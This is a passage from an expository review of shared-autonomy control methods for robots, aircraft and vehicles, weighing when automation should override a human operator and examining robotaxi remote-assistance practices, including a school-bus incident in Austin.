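*Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2019) reports a case in which assistance hindered people because its model of their movement was wrong. Eight people guided a simulated gripper by hand gestures, with and without assistance. The assistance made them faster on an open field but slightly slower when there were obstacles. The researchers had trained the goal predictor on a field without obstacles, so it often mistook a detour round an obstacle for a move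 towards a different object, and participants had to "fight" the controller. Oh and colleagues propose learning α, which sets how control is shared, from recordings in which the person's true goal is known afterwards, so that the person gets more control when the software's prediction tends to be wrong. In a trial with five people, this worked about as well as a hand-written rule.

Assistance can also distort the software's evidence about what the operator wants. Suppose the software favours the red cup and pulls the gripper towards it. If it then treats the gripper's new position as evidence of the operator's goal, its own pull makes it more confident in the red cup, and it pulls harder. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, avoid this by using only the joystick inputs as evidence. Assistance can still affect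 the estimate indirectly by changing those inputs, because their model assumes that the operator steers as if nobody were helping. A person who feels the arm moving towards the cups may relax her hand, or push back harder than she otherwise would.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that waits until it can confidently predict the person's goal may wait for most of the task. Javdani and colleagues had people use a robot arm to guide a fork to one of three bites of food. A conventional blending system helped for only 31 per cent of the time, because it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. By then, the person had usually finished the hardest part, which was turning the fork to point downwards. Every bite required this turn, so the software could have helped with it without knowing which bite the person wanted.

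Their alternative, which first appeared in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), weighs every possible goal by its probability:

expected cost of a move = sum over all goals of P(goal) × remaining cost if that is the goal

The software then makes the move that leaves the least expected work. Suppose that moving the gripper straight ahead would leave six seconds of work whichever cup she wants. Moving towards the blue cup would leave five seconds if she wants blue and eight if she wants red, and moving towards the red cup would do the reverse. If the cups are equally likely, going straight ahead leaves 6 seconds and going towards either cup leaves an average of 6.5, so the arm goes straight ahead. It turns towards the blue cup once the probability that she wants blue passes two thirds, which in the example above happens after her first 10 cm.

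Calculating the best action while the operator's goal is uncertain would be far too slow for an arm that has to respond immediately. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the goal will be certain at the next step, so the software can plan perfectly from there. This let Javdani and colleagues update the assistance 50 times a second, but it also means the software never moves the arm to get information about the goal. They consider this acceptable because the operator keeps supplying information through the joystick, and because an arm that moved just to test the operator's reaction would be irritating.

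Hindsight optimization adds its own movement to the operator's and, unlike blending, does not scale down her command. It also moves the arm when she does nothing. In a first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joystick less, but felt less in control. One participant who had got faster with it said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The participants leaned towards blending, though the difference in preference was not statistically significant.

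In the harder fork experiment, twenty-two people used direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and a fully automatic mode that chose the bite itself. Hindsight optimization was faster and more successful than direct control or blending. Blending was not significantly better than direct control on either measure. This time, participants ranked hindsight optimization above blending, even though each increase in automation reduced their feeling of control. The two experiments are consistent if people accept less control in return for help with something they find difficult, but not with something they could easily manage alone. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same pattern with easy and hard targets.

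The assistance also sometimes failed in the fork experiment because the camera placed a bite slightly off its true position. A person could see the error and nudge the fork into line, but the software kept moving it back to the wrong place. Some people managed to correct it anyway. A better estimate of the person's intention would not have helped, because the software had identified the right bite but had its position wrong. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting this kind of struggle and reducing the assistance.

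### Learning which commands to leave alone

All of these methods require engineers to write down the possible goals and a model of how the machine and the person move. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried to avoid this by training a neural network, through trial and error, to score each available command by how well things are likely to go afterwards. The person's command is one of the network's inputs, and the network can learn to use it as evidence of her goal without being given a list of goals.

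The software does not simply execute the best-scoring command. Reddy and colleagues argue that if it constantly ignored the person, she could no longer see what her actions do and her steering would get worse. It keeps her command if it passes this test:

score of her command − worst score ≥ (1 − t) × (best score − worst score)

The tolerance t ranges from 0, which allows only the best available command, to 1, which allows every command. If the available commands score from −10 to 10 and t is 0.6, the threshold is −2. The software executes a command that scores 0 unchanged, although a better one exists. It replaces a command that scores −5 with the most similar command that scores at least −2.

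The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The software could not detect the flags, so it relied on the player to find the landing site. In simulations with an artificial player that reacted too slowly, assistance raised the rate of successful landings from 15 to 29 per cent and cut crashes from 75 to 19 per cent. The software had learned to stay in the air, and by itself it crashed in only 16 per cent of attempts but landed successfully in fewer than 3 per cent.

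Twelve people then played 30 rounds with the assistance and 30 without it. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with it. Assisted players landed more often than the software alone, but also crashed more often. Players found the assistance somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed their descent too much in order to keep the craft stable.

Reddy and colleagues also had four people land a real quadrotor drone on a pad with its camera facing an object such as a red chair. They again did much better with assistance, but the experiment barely tested the scoring rule, because the researchers set t to 1 whenever the pilot was pressing a key and to 0 whenever she was not. The drone therefore executed her commands exactly as given, and the software flew it when she let go. The experiment's success supports this arrangement, called traded control, rather than the selective correction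 of commands.

The rule doesn't need a list of goals, but someone must define success, and the software needs a lot of practice. Schaff and Walter object in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) that this kind of learning takes so many attempts that asking a person for feedback after each one may be exhausting or impossible. Researchers therefore let the software practise alone or with an artificial player first. An artificial player can be a poor substitute for the eventual user. One of Reddy and colleagues' artificial players only indicated the direction of the landing site and never fired the main engine. Software trained with that player landed the craft in 46 per cent of its attempts, while software trained with the slow player never landed it when paired with the player that only indicated direction.

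Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, offer a way to learn assistance from examples of good performance, without scores or an artificial user. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, train such a model on recordings of the task done well. In training, the model learns to remove random noise from the recorded actions, given the situation in which each one took place. Once it is in use, the software adds noise to the operator's command on purpose:

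noisy command = √ā × her command + √(1 − ā) × random noise

The quantity ā shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the software adds more noise. At ā = 0.64, the result is 0.8 times her command plus 0.6 times the noise. The model then removes the noise step by step. Because the model was trained only on good examples, the cleaned-up command is closer to what a skilled performer would have done in that situation.

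The designer sets how much the machine changes the operator's command by choosing the forward diffusion ratio, which is the number of noise steps the software adds divided by the number needed to erase the command. At 0 her command goes through unchanged, while at 1 it is erased and the machine does something typical of the recordings, whatever she wanted. For ratios in between, Yoneda and colleagues give a formula for a limit on how far the executed command is likely to be from hers, and this limit loosens as the ratio rises. They report better performance for several kinds of pilot on simulated control tasks.

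This method uses the recordings in place of a reward or a list of goals. If every recorded drone landed on the pad, the correction will tend to push the drone towards the pad even when the pilot has a good reason to land beside it, because the model treats an unusual command much like a clumsy one. The random noise also means that the same command in the same situation can produce slightly different movements.

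### Changing as little as safety allows

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the operator's command that keeps the machine within a set of safe states. The designer defines this set, which could be, for example, all positions in which the arm touches nothing. Most commands need no change. The filter is not designed to help the operator do her task well.

If a filter stepped in only at the edge of the safe set, it would often be too late, since a machine cannot stop instantly. Engineers therefore use a control barrier function, a measure of how far the machine is from danger, and limit how quickly that measure may shrink. For a robot driving towards a wall, the measure can simply be the distance:

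approach speed ≤ 0.5 per second × distance to the wall

At 2 m from the wall the limit is 1 m/s, so a command of 0.8 m/s goes through unchanged. The command meets the limit at 1.6 m. Closer than that, the filter reduces it, to 0.5 m/s at 1 m and to 5 cm/s at 10 cm. If the operator keeps holding the joystick forward, the robot slows as it approaches the wall and, in theory, never touches it. The filter does not change a command to reverse away from the wall.

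The filter needs the positions of obstacles and a prediction of how the machine will move, but it doesn't need to be told whether the operator is fetching a cup or a spoon. It will not protect a glass door that the sensors miss. It can also block a legitimate task, such as pushing a door open, which requires the robot to touch the door. If obstacles close in from several sides, there may be no safe command left.

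A filter can repair the main weakness of blending if it checks the command after the averaging. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, built such a system for a robot arm. Their filter, BarrierIK, sits in the software that converts a desired hand position into joint angles, and for each obstacle it requires:

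change in clearance + γ × clearance + β × clearance³ ≥ 0

Clearance is the distance between the arm and the obstacle minus a safety margin. The positive constants γ and β set how fast the arm may approach the obstacle. The software looks for joint angles that meet this condition and follow the blended command as closely as possible.

Guler and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in simulation. One ignored obstacles, and the other penalized closeness to them but could accept that penalty to follow the command more accurately. Each controller ran 40 times through a shelf-like frame with narrow openings and 40 times among slowly moving obstacles. The path they had to follow through the frame deliberately cut into its edges.

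| Average collisions per run | Ignoring obstacles | Penalty | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf-like frame | 44.13 | 19.30 | 16.80 |
| Moving obstacles | 13.43 | 1.55 | 2.05 |

BarrierIK had somewhat fewer collisions than the penalty method in the frame and slightly more among moving obstacles, although the second difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Guler and colleagues emphasize that BarrierIK's contacts were shorter and shallower, which is a real benefit. But seventeen collisions per run is a lot for a method whose appeal is that it treats safety as a strict requirement. The researchers attribute the collisions to the arm moving in discrete steps, the solver satisfying the safety condition only approximately, and the filter ignoring the speed of moving obstacles. The mathematical guarantee applies to an idealized filter, so the one in the robot has to be tested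 like any other software. BarrierIK also moved the joints more jerkily than the penalty method.

Ten people then used a virtual-reality headset to move three cubes through clutter into a basket. They tried all three controllers, each with and without blended assistance. Assistance tended to increase collisions for the two controllers without the filter, which is consistent with the idea that averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. BarrierIK had the fewest collisions of the assisted versions, but it had even fewer without assistance. For avoiding collisions alone, it would have been best to filter the person's commands without adding assistance.

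Some participants liked plain control, with neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance, and others liked assistance combined with BarrierIK. The versions in between were less popular. With ten participants, none of the differences between versions on the combined rating was statistically significant, so the study's abstract goes too far in mentioning an overall preference for the combined system. Guler and colleagues acknowledge the lack of significance in their results and call the patterns indicative trends. They haven't yet tried the filter on a physical robot.

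### Who needs to know the goal, and who changes the most commands

In the studies described here, researchers measured times, landings and collisions but did not report what share of an operator's commands the software changed. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Does it need her goal? | What else it needs | Which commands it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
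| Blending towards a goal | Yes, one predicted goal | A way to reach the goal | Every command that differs from the machine's, whenever α is above 0 |
| Hindsight optimization | Only probabilities over a list of goals | The cost of reaching each goal | Nearly all, from the first moment |
| Learned scoring | No list, but it picks up hints from her commands | A definition of success and much practice | Only those below the threshold, sometimes drastically |
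| Diffusion | No | Recordings of good performance | Nearly all, usually by a limited amount |
| Safety filter | No | Obstacle positions and a model of the machine | Only those that would bring danger too close too fast |

A method that uses less information about the operator's goal does not always interfere less. Diffusion needs no goal, yet it adds noise to every command and then removes it, so even an expert's command comes out slightly different. Hindsight optimization can help continuously because it works even when the goal is uncertain. Blending that waits for confidence interferes less often, which made it unhelpful in the fork experiment. A safety filter leaves the operator's commands unchanged for most of a task in open space, but in a cluttered cupboard it might alter them almost all the time.

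These formulas don't specify what the operator sees. Only Owan and colleagues built a signal into the system. A force on the control handle pulled the operator's hand towards the machine's planned path, more stiffly when α was high, so she could feel where the machine was heading and how confident it was. With the other methods, the operator gets no signal of the correction unless the designer adds a display, although she can easily tell when a filter slows her robot before a wall.

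Combining methods makes a correction harder for the operator to interpret. In BarrierIK's assisted mode, the software averages her command with its own and then filters the result. If the arm swerves, she can't tell whether the software misjudged her goal or avoided an obstacle she hadn't seen, and she would need to respond differently in each case. The software has the original, blended and filtered commands at every step, so it could record or display all three with little extra work.

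## When is a machine justified in overriding the operator?

When a safety filter stops a robot arm short of a wine glass, it may have saved the glass or only got in the operator's way. The filter cannot determine which with certainty, so its designers have to decide how likely damage must be before it overrides the operator.

### How sure the software has to be

The software can make two mistakes. It can let a wrong command through, which causes a loss C1, or it can block a right one, which causes a loss C2. Let p be the probability that the command is wrong, given everything the software knows. Letting the command through costs p × C1 on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C2. Blocking is cheaper when the first amount is larger than the second, which gives the rule:

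override if p > C2 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If a wrong command does 100 units of harm and a needless block does 5, the software should override the operator when the probability that her command is wrong exceeds 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8 per cent, even if she is probably right. If a needless block does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 16.7 per cent.

The probability p is usually lower than a detector's accuracy suggests, because most commands are right. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is wrong, and a detector flags 95 per cent of wrong commands and 1 per cent of right ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it flags 95 of the 100 wrong ones and 999 of the 99,900 right ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, so p after an alarm is about 8.7 per cent.

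The detector is accurate enough to justify overriding when C2, the cost of blocking a right command, is 5, but not when it is 20. If the software never overrides, the 100 wrong commands cost 10,000. If it overrides at every alarm and C2 is 5, the five wrong commands it misses cost 500 and the 999 right ones it blocks cost 4,995, for a total of 5,495. If C2 is 20, the total is 20,480, more than double the cost of never overriding.

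Reducing false alarms raises p much more than catching the last few errors. A detector that caught all 100 wrong commands would raise p only to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.4 per cent would raise it to 19 per cent, which is enough to justify overriding in both cases.

The rule assumes that an override always prevents the harm. If an override works only half the time, C1 is halved in the formula, and the threshold for C2 = 5 rises to 9.1 per cent, just above what this detector achieves. The losses also depend partly on whose interests count. A robotaxi company might value a needless stop at one minute's delay, but a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the robotaxi would value it very differently.

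### Warning her first

The software could also warn the operator, or ask her to confirm the command. Suppose that a false warning costs 1, because it distracts her, and that she heeds 80 per cent of correct warnings in time. With the same detector, the average loss per alarm is:

| Response to an alarm | C2 = 5 | C2 = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Let the command through | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Override the operator | 4.6 | 18.3 |
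| Warn her, with time to respond | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Warn her too late | 9.6 | 9.6 |

A timely warning is the best choice in both columns because it does not change the operator's correct commands. When C2 is 5, overriding is better than warning only if she heeds fewer than about 58 per cent of the correct warnings.

Aviation provides some evidence that warnings work. After ground-proximity warnings came into use in 1975, accidents in which crews flew controllable airliners into the ground fell sharply, according to Billings's NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). But a warning can't help a pilot who has fainted, and it is little help to one who is too disoriented to act on it.

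It also doesn't help a remote operator if it arrives too late. With the link delay and one-second reaction time from the earlier driving example, her response takes effect after 1.5 seconds. Suppose a car at 30 mph must begin to brake within 15 metres, which it covers in 1.1 seconds. A driver inside the car who reacts in one second would brake just soon enough, but a remote driver with the same reaction time would brake too late, so only the software can stop the car in time.

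A machine that can safely stop, unlike an aeroplane in flight, may be able to override the operator first and ask her afterwards. The robot arm could halt before the glass and wait for her to press a button to continue. A mistaken override then delays her by only a couple of seconds, which lowers C2 and makes it reasonable to stop on weaker evidence.

### Doing what she failed to do, or stopping what she wants to do

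In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analysed when a car should take authority from its driver without waiting for her consent. They distinguished a driver who fails to do something necessary from one who is about to do something dangerous.

In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not. The software can warn her or apply the brakes itself. The chance of preventing a crash is:

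with a warning = P(software recognises the danger) × P(software recognises that she is not braking) × P(she responds)

with automatic braking = P(software recognises the danger) × P(software recognises that she is not braking)

If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, a warning prevents 66 per cent of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. Automatic braking can never do worse on this measure, because the last probability applies only to the warning and cannot exceed 1. The two are equally likely to respond to a danger that does not exist. But a false warning irritates the driver and makes her trust the system less, while hard braking on a clear road could get her hit from behind.

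Waiting gives the software more evidence, which reduces false alarms. This works much better for automatic braking than for warnings, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

In the second case, the driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The software can warn her, or it can stiffen the steering wheel so that she has to push harder, which Inagaki and Sheridan call soft protection. Hard protection, which ignores her steering for a while, prevents the most crashes because it does not depend on her changing her mind. But if the software is wrong about the other car, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection still lets her make it. The software also has to work out what she intends, perhaps from her glances in the mirror, which is harder than detecting whether she is pressing the brake.

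Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machine-initiated action is indispensable for avoiding accidents in both cases. Their equations show that it prevents more accidents than a warning does. But the equations contain only probabilities, so they cannot show whether these benefits outweigh the harm from false interventions. That depends on C1, C2 and how often drivers are wrong.

Inagaki and Sheridan also describe earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, in which drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lanes. The software made no errors, so the drivers were not reacting to false interventions. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest letting the driver take authority back, as soft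 protection does. The drivers' dislike doesn't prove that hard protection is wrong, but it matters in practice because the protection has no effect if people switch it off.

### Who should have the last word?

Billings argues that the human should always be able to overrule the machine, because the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight and so needs the authority to ensure it. Automated systems can also fail in ways that nobody predicted, and part of the pilot's job is to detect these failures and carry on without the automation.

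Billings's strongest argument concerns emergencies that the designers did not foresee. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically, leaving the crew in a situation for which nobody had written a program. Billings argues that people are good at picking out a signal from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and applying old experience to a new problem. A limit that the pilot cannot exceed gives the final decision to an absent designer who made it years earlier. Billings still allows exceptions, since his guideline is not to foreclose the pilot's authority "without truly compelling reasons".

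The opposite position is that the machine should override the pilot at the edge of a safety envelope, the set of conditions in which the aircraft can fly safely, and leave her in control within it. There is a good case for this too. Human error contributes to about two thirds of airline accidents, by Billings's own account. A frightened pilot also can't easily judge how hard she can pull before the wing stalls, while a computer can measure the remaining margin many times a second. If she trusts the limit, she can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make.

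The third position is that authority should move to whichever party can act. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether an intelligent machine should "sit back" when it detects that a person is late or making an apparent mistake. They also weaken Billings's argument from responsibility. If a person had far too little time to act, they write, it may be unwise to blame her only because she had all the authority. Final authority does not help her if the accident happens before she can use it. But someone has to decide when authority moves. If the machine decides, the third position has the same problem as the second, because the machine may be wrong about the pilot's ability as well as about the danger.

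The disagreement is therefore largely about how often the machine is right when the operator is wrong or absent, compared with how often the operator knows better than the machine. Two aviation technologies offer some evidence.

### Pulling up at the last second

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying working fighter jets into the ground. This can happen when a pilot is distracted or disoriented, or faints in a tight turn. The software compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35 version first prompts the pilot, takes over if she does not respond, and then returns control to her.

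*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's introduction to open-source versions of the technology, ranks the system's requirements. The first is to do no harm, so the software disables itself if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. The second is not to interfere unless a collision is imminent, and avoiding the ground comes third. This is almost the opposite of a naive use of the override rule, which would make the system step in at the slightest suspicion because a pilot's death is a far greater loss than a few seconds of unwanted climbing.

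This order makes sense if C2 includes what the pilot does after a false alarm. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) observe in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US aviation regulator, that operators of private aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off needlessly. Three needless climbs take only a few seconds of a pilot's time, but if they lead her to switch off Auto GCAS, she loses all of its protection afterwards.

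False alarms are a serious risk because imminent collisions are so rare. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports an official estimate that the collision-avoidance system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the service life of a fleet of more than 3,200 F-35s, or about one for every 120 jets. If we assume that each jet flies for 8,000 hours, the system would prevent about one collision per million flying hours. A system that pulled up needlessly once in 1,000 hours would do so about a thousand times for every crash it prevented.

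Automatic ground collision avoidance software waits before overriding the pilot. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes extremely agile manoeuvres at the last second. Aviation Today (2018) explains that the system acts once the aircraft has passed the point at which a pilot could still react, and a test pilot who worked on it gives a figure of 1.5 seconds, based on extensive testing. The thinking is that a conscious pilot who knew where she was would already have pulled up. Her inaction is evidence that she can't act, so waiting strengthens the case for overriding her.

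How long the system can wait before overriding depends on how well the aircraft can escape. A fighter has the power to climb steeply after rolling its wings level, so the system can act late. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn quickly. The FAA VAIL project describes software for them that chooses between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. LeClair and colleagues tested a system of this kind in a light aircraft on 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. They report few needless activations but also critical deficiencies in the software. The flight time was also far too short to measure the rate of a rare failure.

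The record in fighters is impressive. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to the FAA VAIL project, the F-16 had no accidents of this type in the more than eight years after the system was installed. AFRL helped develop the system, so it isn't a neutral judge, and counting a "save" means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. There is little doubt about at least one case, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. A pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre, and the software rolled the jet upright and away from the ground. Applying the rule fully would also require the number of needless pull-ups and of any accidents they caused.

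Auto GCAS fits the third position best. Authority moves to the software when the pilot seems unable to act and returns to the pilot once the danger has passed. Defence Blog notes that the pilot has an override, so a conscious pilot who disagrees with the software can still overrule it. The system therefore contradicts Billings less than it might seem to.

### Limits that yield and limits that do not

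A flight limit is harder to justify than Auto GCAS because it overrides a pilot who is awake and pulling on the controls, while Auto GCAS mostly acts when a pilot does nothing.

The Airbus A320 has hard limits. Its flight computers stop the pilot from exceeding certain values of pitch, bank and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to Billings, the pilot can override these limits only by switching off parts of the flight-control computers or by flying below the values at which the protection cuts out. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 has soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by applying more force. Boeing also chose soft limits for its fly-by-wire airliners, starting with the 777.

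Billings prefers soft limits, and cites an airliner whose crew had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. In several other emergencies, pilots manoeuvred so hard that they exceeded the aircraft's legal load limit. Nearly all of these aircraft survived, though with damage. Billings argues that hard limits would have made such manoeuvres impossible.

These cases show that a pilot sometimes has a good reason to go beyond normal operation, but not that every hard limit is a mistake. A hard limit at 60 or 70 degrees of bank, for example, would have allowed the 50-degree turn. One would also have to count the accidents in which a pilot exceeded a limit by mistake and a hard limit would have saved her. Billings concedes that such emergencies are so rare that evidence for either philosophy is hard to find.

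The override rule suggests a different argument for soft limits, which is that they let the software learn from the pilot's response. Suppose that p is 8.7 per cent when the controls stiffen. Pilots push through the resistance in 90 per cent of the cases in which they are right, but in only 20 per cent of those in which they are wrong, because the resistance makes them notice the mistake. If the pilot pushes through, p falls to:

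(0.087 × 0.2) ÷ (0.087 × 0.2 + 0.913 × 0.9) = 2.1 per cent

This is below the threshold of 4.8 per cent, so the software should now let her continue. By pulling hard, she has in effect confirmed her command, much faster than she could have read a message. But if she panics and pulls just as hard when she is wrong, the force of her pull gives no information about whether she is right, and a hard limit is safer.

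The F-16 combines hard limits in its flight controls with a ground-avoidance system that the pilot can override. This division seems sensible because the flight computers can measure the angle of attack fairly directly, and a pilot rarely gains anything by stalling. The ground-avoidance software relies on a predicted path, a terrain map and an inference that an inactive pilot is incapacitated, so it can be wrong in more ways. Even a direct measurement can be wrong, as when faulty sensors gave false readings in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

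### When the pilot is somewhere else

Moving the pilot to the ground strengthens the case for letting the machine act in an emergency. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a remote pilot's last chance to prevent a crash comes half a second earlier than it would for a pilot on board. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 25 metres in that time. The software can still wait until its own escape manoeuvre would only just succeed, so there is a longer period in which only the software can prevent the crash. Automatic ground avoidance does not need a pilot on board; *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations and Flight Test* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of it on a small unmanned aircraft.

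Distance also makes the pilot's inaction harder to interpret. If a pilot on board has not pulled up by the last second, she is probably unable to. A remote pilot may have pulled up 200 milliseconds ago, with the command still in transit. Software that treats a lack of input as evidence that the pilot cannot act has to allow for this delay, or it will override pilots who have already pulled up.

Delay also affects soft limits, which the operator can override by pushing harder against the control's resistance. She feels the resistance a quarter of a second late, and her stronger push takes another quarter of a second to reach the aircraft. In the meantime, the software must either enforce the limit or let her original command through. If it enforces the limit, she cannot override it for at least half a second, which may be too long to dodge another aircraft but is harmless for a robot arm.

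The losses change too. A drone that hits a hillside has nobody on board, so C1 may be only the price of the drone, whereas for a robotaxi with passengers it is as high as for any other car. A drone's pilot may even want to crash it, for example into an empty field if the engine is failing and there is a village beyond. Software that pulled the drone up would then make things worse. The pilot therefore needs a way to overrule the software, with a time stamp on her instruction so that the software can reject it if it arrives too late.

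Billings's argument about unforeseen emergencies still applies to remote operation, but less strongly. The remote operator can reason about something no designer expected, but only from what the link shows her. She should usually defer to the machine about whether it will hit something in the next second. Her judgement is more useful for working out what a scene means, such as whether a man waving at the car is a police officer, though she can be wrong there too, as the school-bus case in the robotaxi records shows.

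### What the cases support

A machine is most clearly justified in overriding the operator when there is no time to do anything gentler. It should instead warn the operator if they could respond in time, or stop and ask if it can.

Even when time is short, an override needs strong evidence that something is wrong, particularly if the override is itself dangerous and hard to undo. Some propeller aircraft had a device that sensed a loss of thrust and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. It was meant to help the pilot if an engine failed shortly after take-off, when the drag of the dead propeller can make the aircraft very hard to control. The case for acting automatically looked good because there was little time and the possible harm was severe. But Billings reports several accidents in which these devices, which did not notify the pilot before acting, shut down engines that were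 working.

A machine can justifiably override the operator on weaker evidence when the harm it would prevent is severe and irreversible, but it needs stronger evidence when a mistaken override would do more harm. Stopping a robot arm before it hits a wine glass is justified, even though a broken glass is a minor loss, because an unnecessary stop does even less harm. Shutting down an engine to protect lives requires much more certainty because a mistaken shutdown could also endanger lives.

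The intervention should also be narrow, removing the danger and leaving the rest of the task to the operator. Auto GCAS, for example, only pulls the jet away from the ground. A simple manoeuvre is easier to test, and the pilot can learn to recognise it. She must also be able to cancel it in practice. Piper once sold light aircraft that lowered their own landing gear when speed and power were low, in case the pilot had forgotten. The system worked, but a pilot who wanted to fly slowly at altitude had to keep pressing a bypass switch, which Billings notes was difficult when she needed both hands for the controls.

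Finally, control should return to the operator promptly, but only if she is ready for it. LeClair and colleagues list three ways to end an automatic recovery. The autopilot can keep flying until the pilot disengages it, switch off and return control at once, or go back to its previous state. An alert pilot whose aircraft has just climbed needlessly will probably want control at once, but one who is just starting to regain consciousness needs the autopilot to keep flying. The software often can't tell these cases apart, so with a remote operator it should keep control until she confirms that she has taken over, as in any other handoff across a slow link.

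## What happens in robotaxi fleets when the remote human is wrong?

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies to ask whether their remote operators may drive the vehicles, how often the operators step in and whether they have ever contributed to a crash. Most of the companies replied that the automated system makes the final decision. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks act on a remote operator's suggestion "only if and when" they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Nuro's can override one that would create a risk.

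Waymo and Tesla give their remote operators very different powers. Operators at both companies have made mistakes that their cars did not prevent.

### Advice at Waymo, direct control at Tesla

Waymo's remote operators, whom it calls agents, answer questions from the cars but do not watch over them. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the automated system sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, such as whether the cabin is clean or which way to go round an obstacle. An agent qualified for that type of question answers it, on average within seconds, and returns to a common pool. The automated system keeps driving throughout and can use or reject the answer. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

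About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, though not all of the vehicles are on the road at once. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. To cover that distance at 25 mph, each agent would have to drive 14 cars at once, so the agents cannot be secretly driving the fleet. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The senator's office objects that these agents have not had to pass an American driving test.

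Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla's operators have more power over the car. According to Tesla's letter, they can give advice, change the car's path or destination, and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take direct control, but only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its automated system grants access. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

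Tesla writes that all remote actions take place within a "safety envelope". Its examples are starting from a standstill, limiting speed and acceleration, and checking the connection and the vehicle's health. None of these would stop an operator from driving into a wall. Tesla introduces the list with "such as", so there may be an obstacle check it did not mention.

All seven companies withheld how often their remote operators step in. Waymo called the number of requests a trade secret and "not material" to judging its system, while May Mobility argued that such figures could mislead because companies count differently. Waymo and Tesla also did not answer the question about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. One of Waymo's agents had given a car a wrong answer about a school bus five weeks before the date of the company's letter. Two of Tesla's cars had crashed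 while remote operators were driving them by the date of its letter.

### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account of the school-bus incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

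The Waymo car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past on the Waymo's side of the road before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

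Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask its question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events and does not explain why the agent answered "No". The senator's office wondered whether the agent had an American licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so the objection to overseas staff does not apply here. Delay is also an unlikely cause, because the bus and the Waymo were both standing still, so a picture from half a second earlier would have shown much the same scene. A passing car may have blocked the view, the picture may have been poor, or the agent may have made a mistake.

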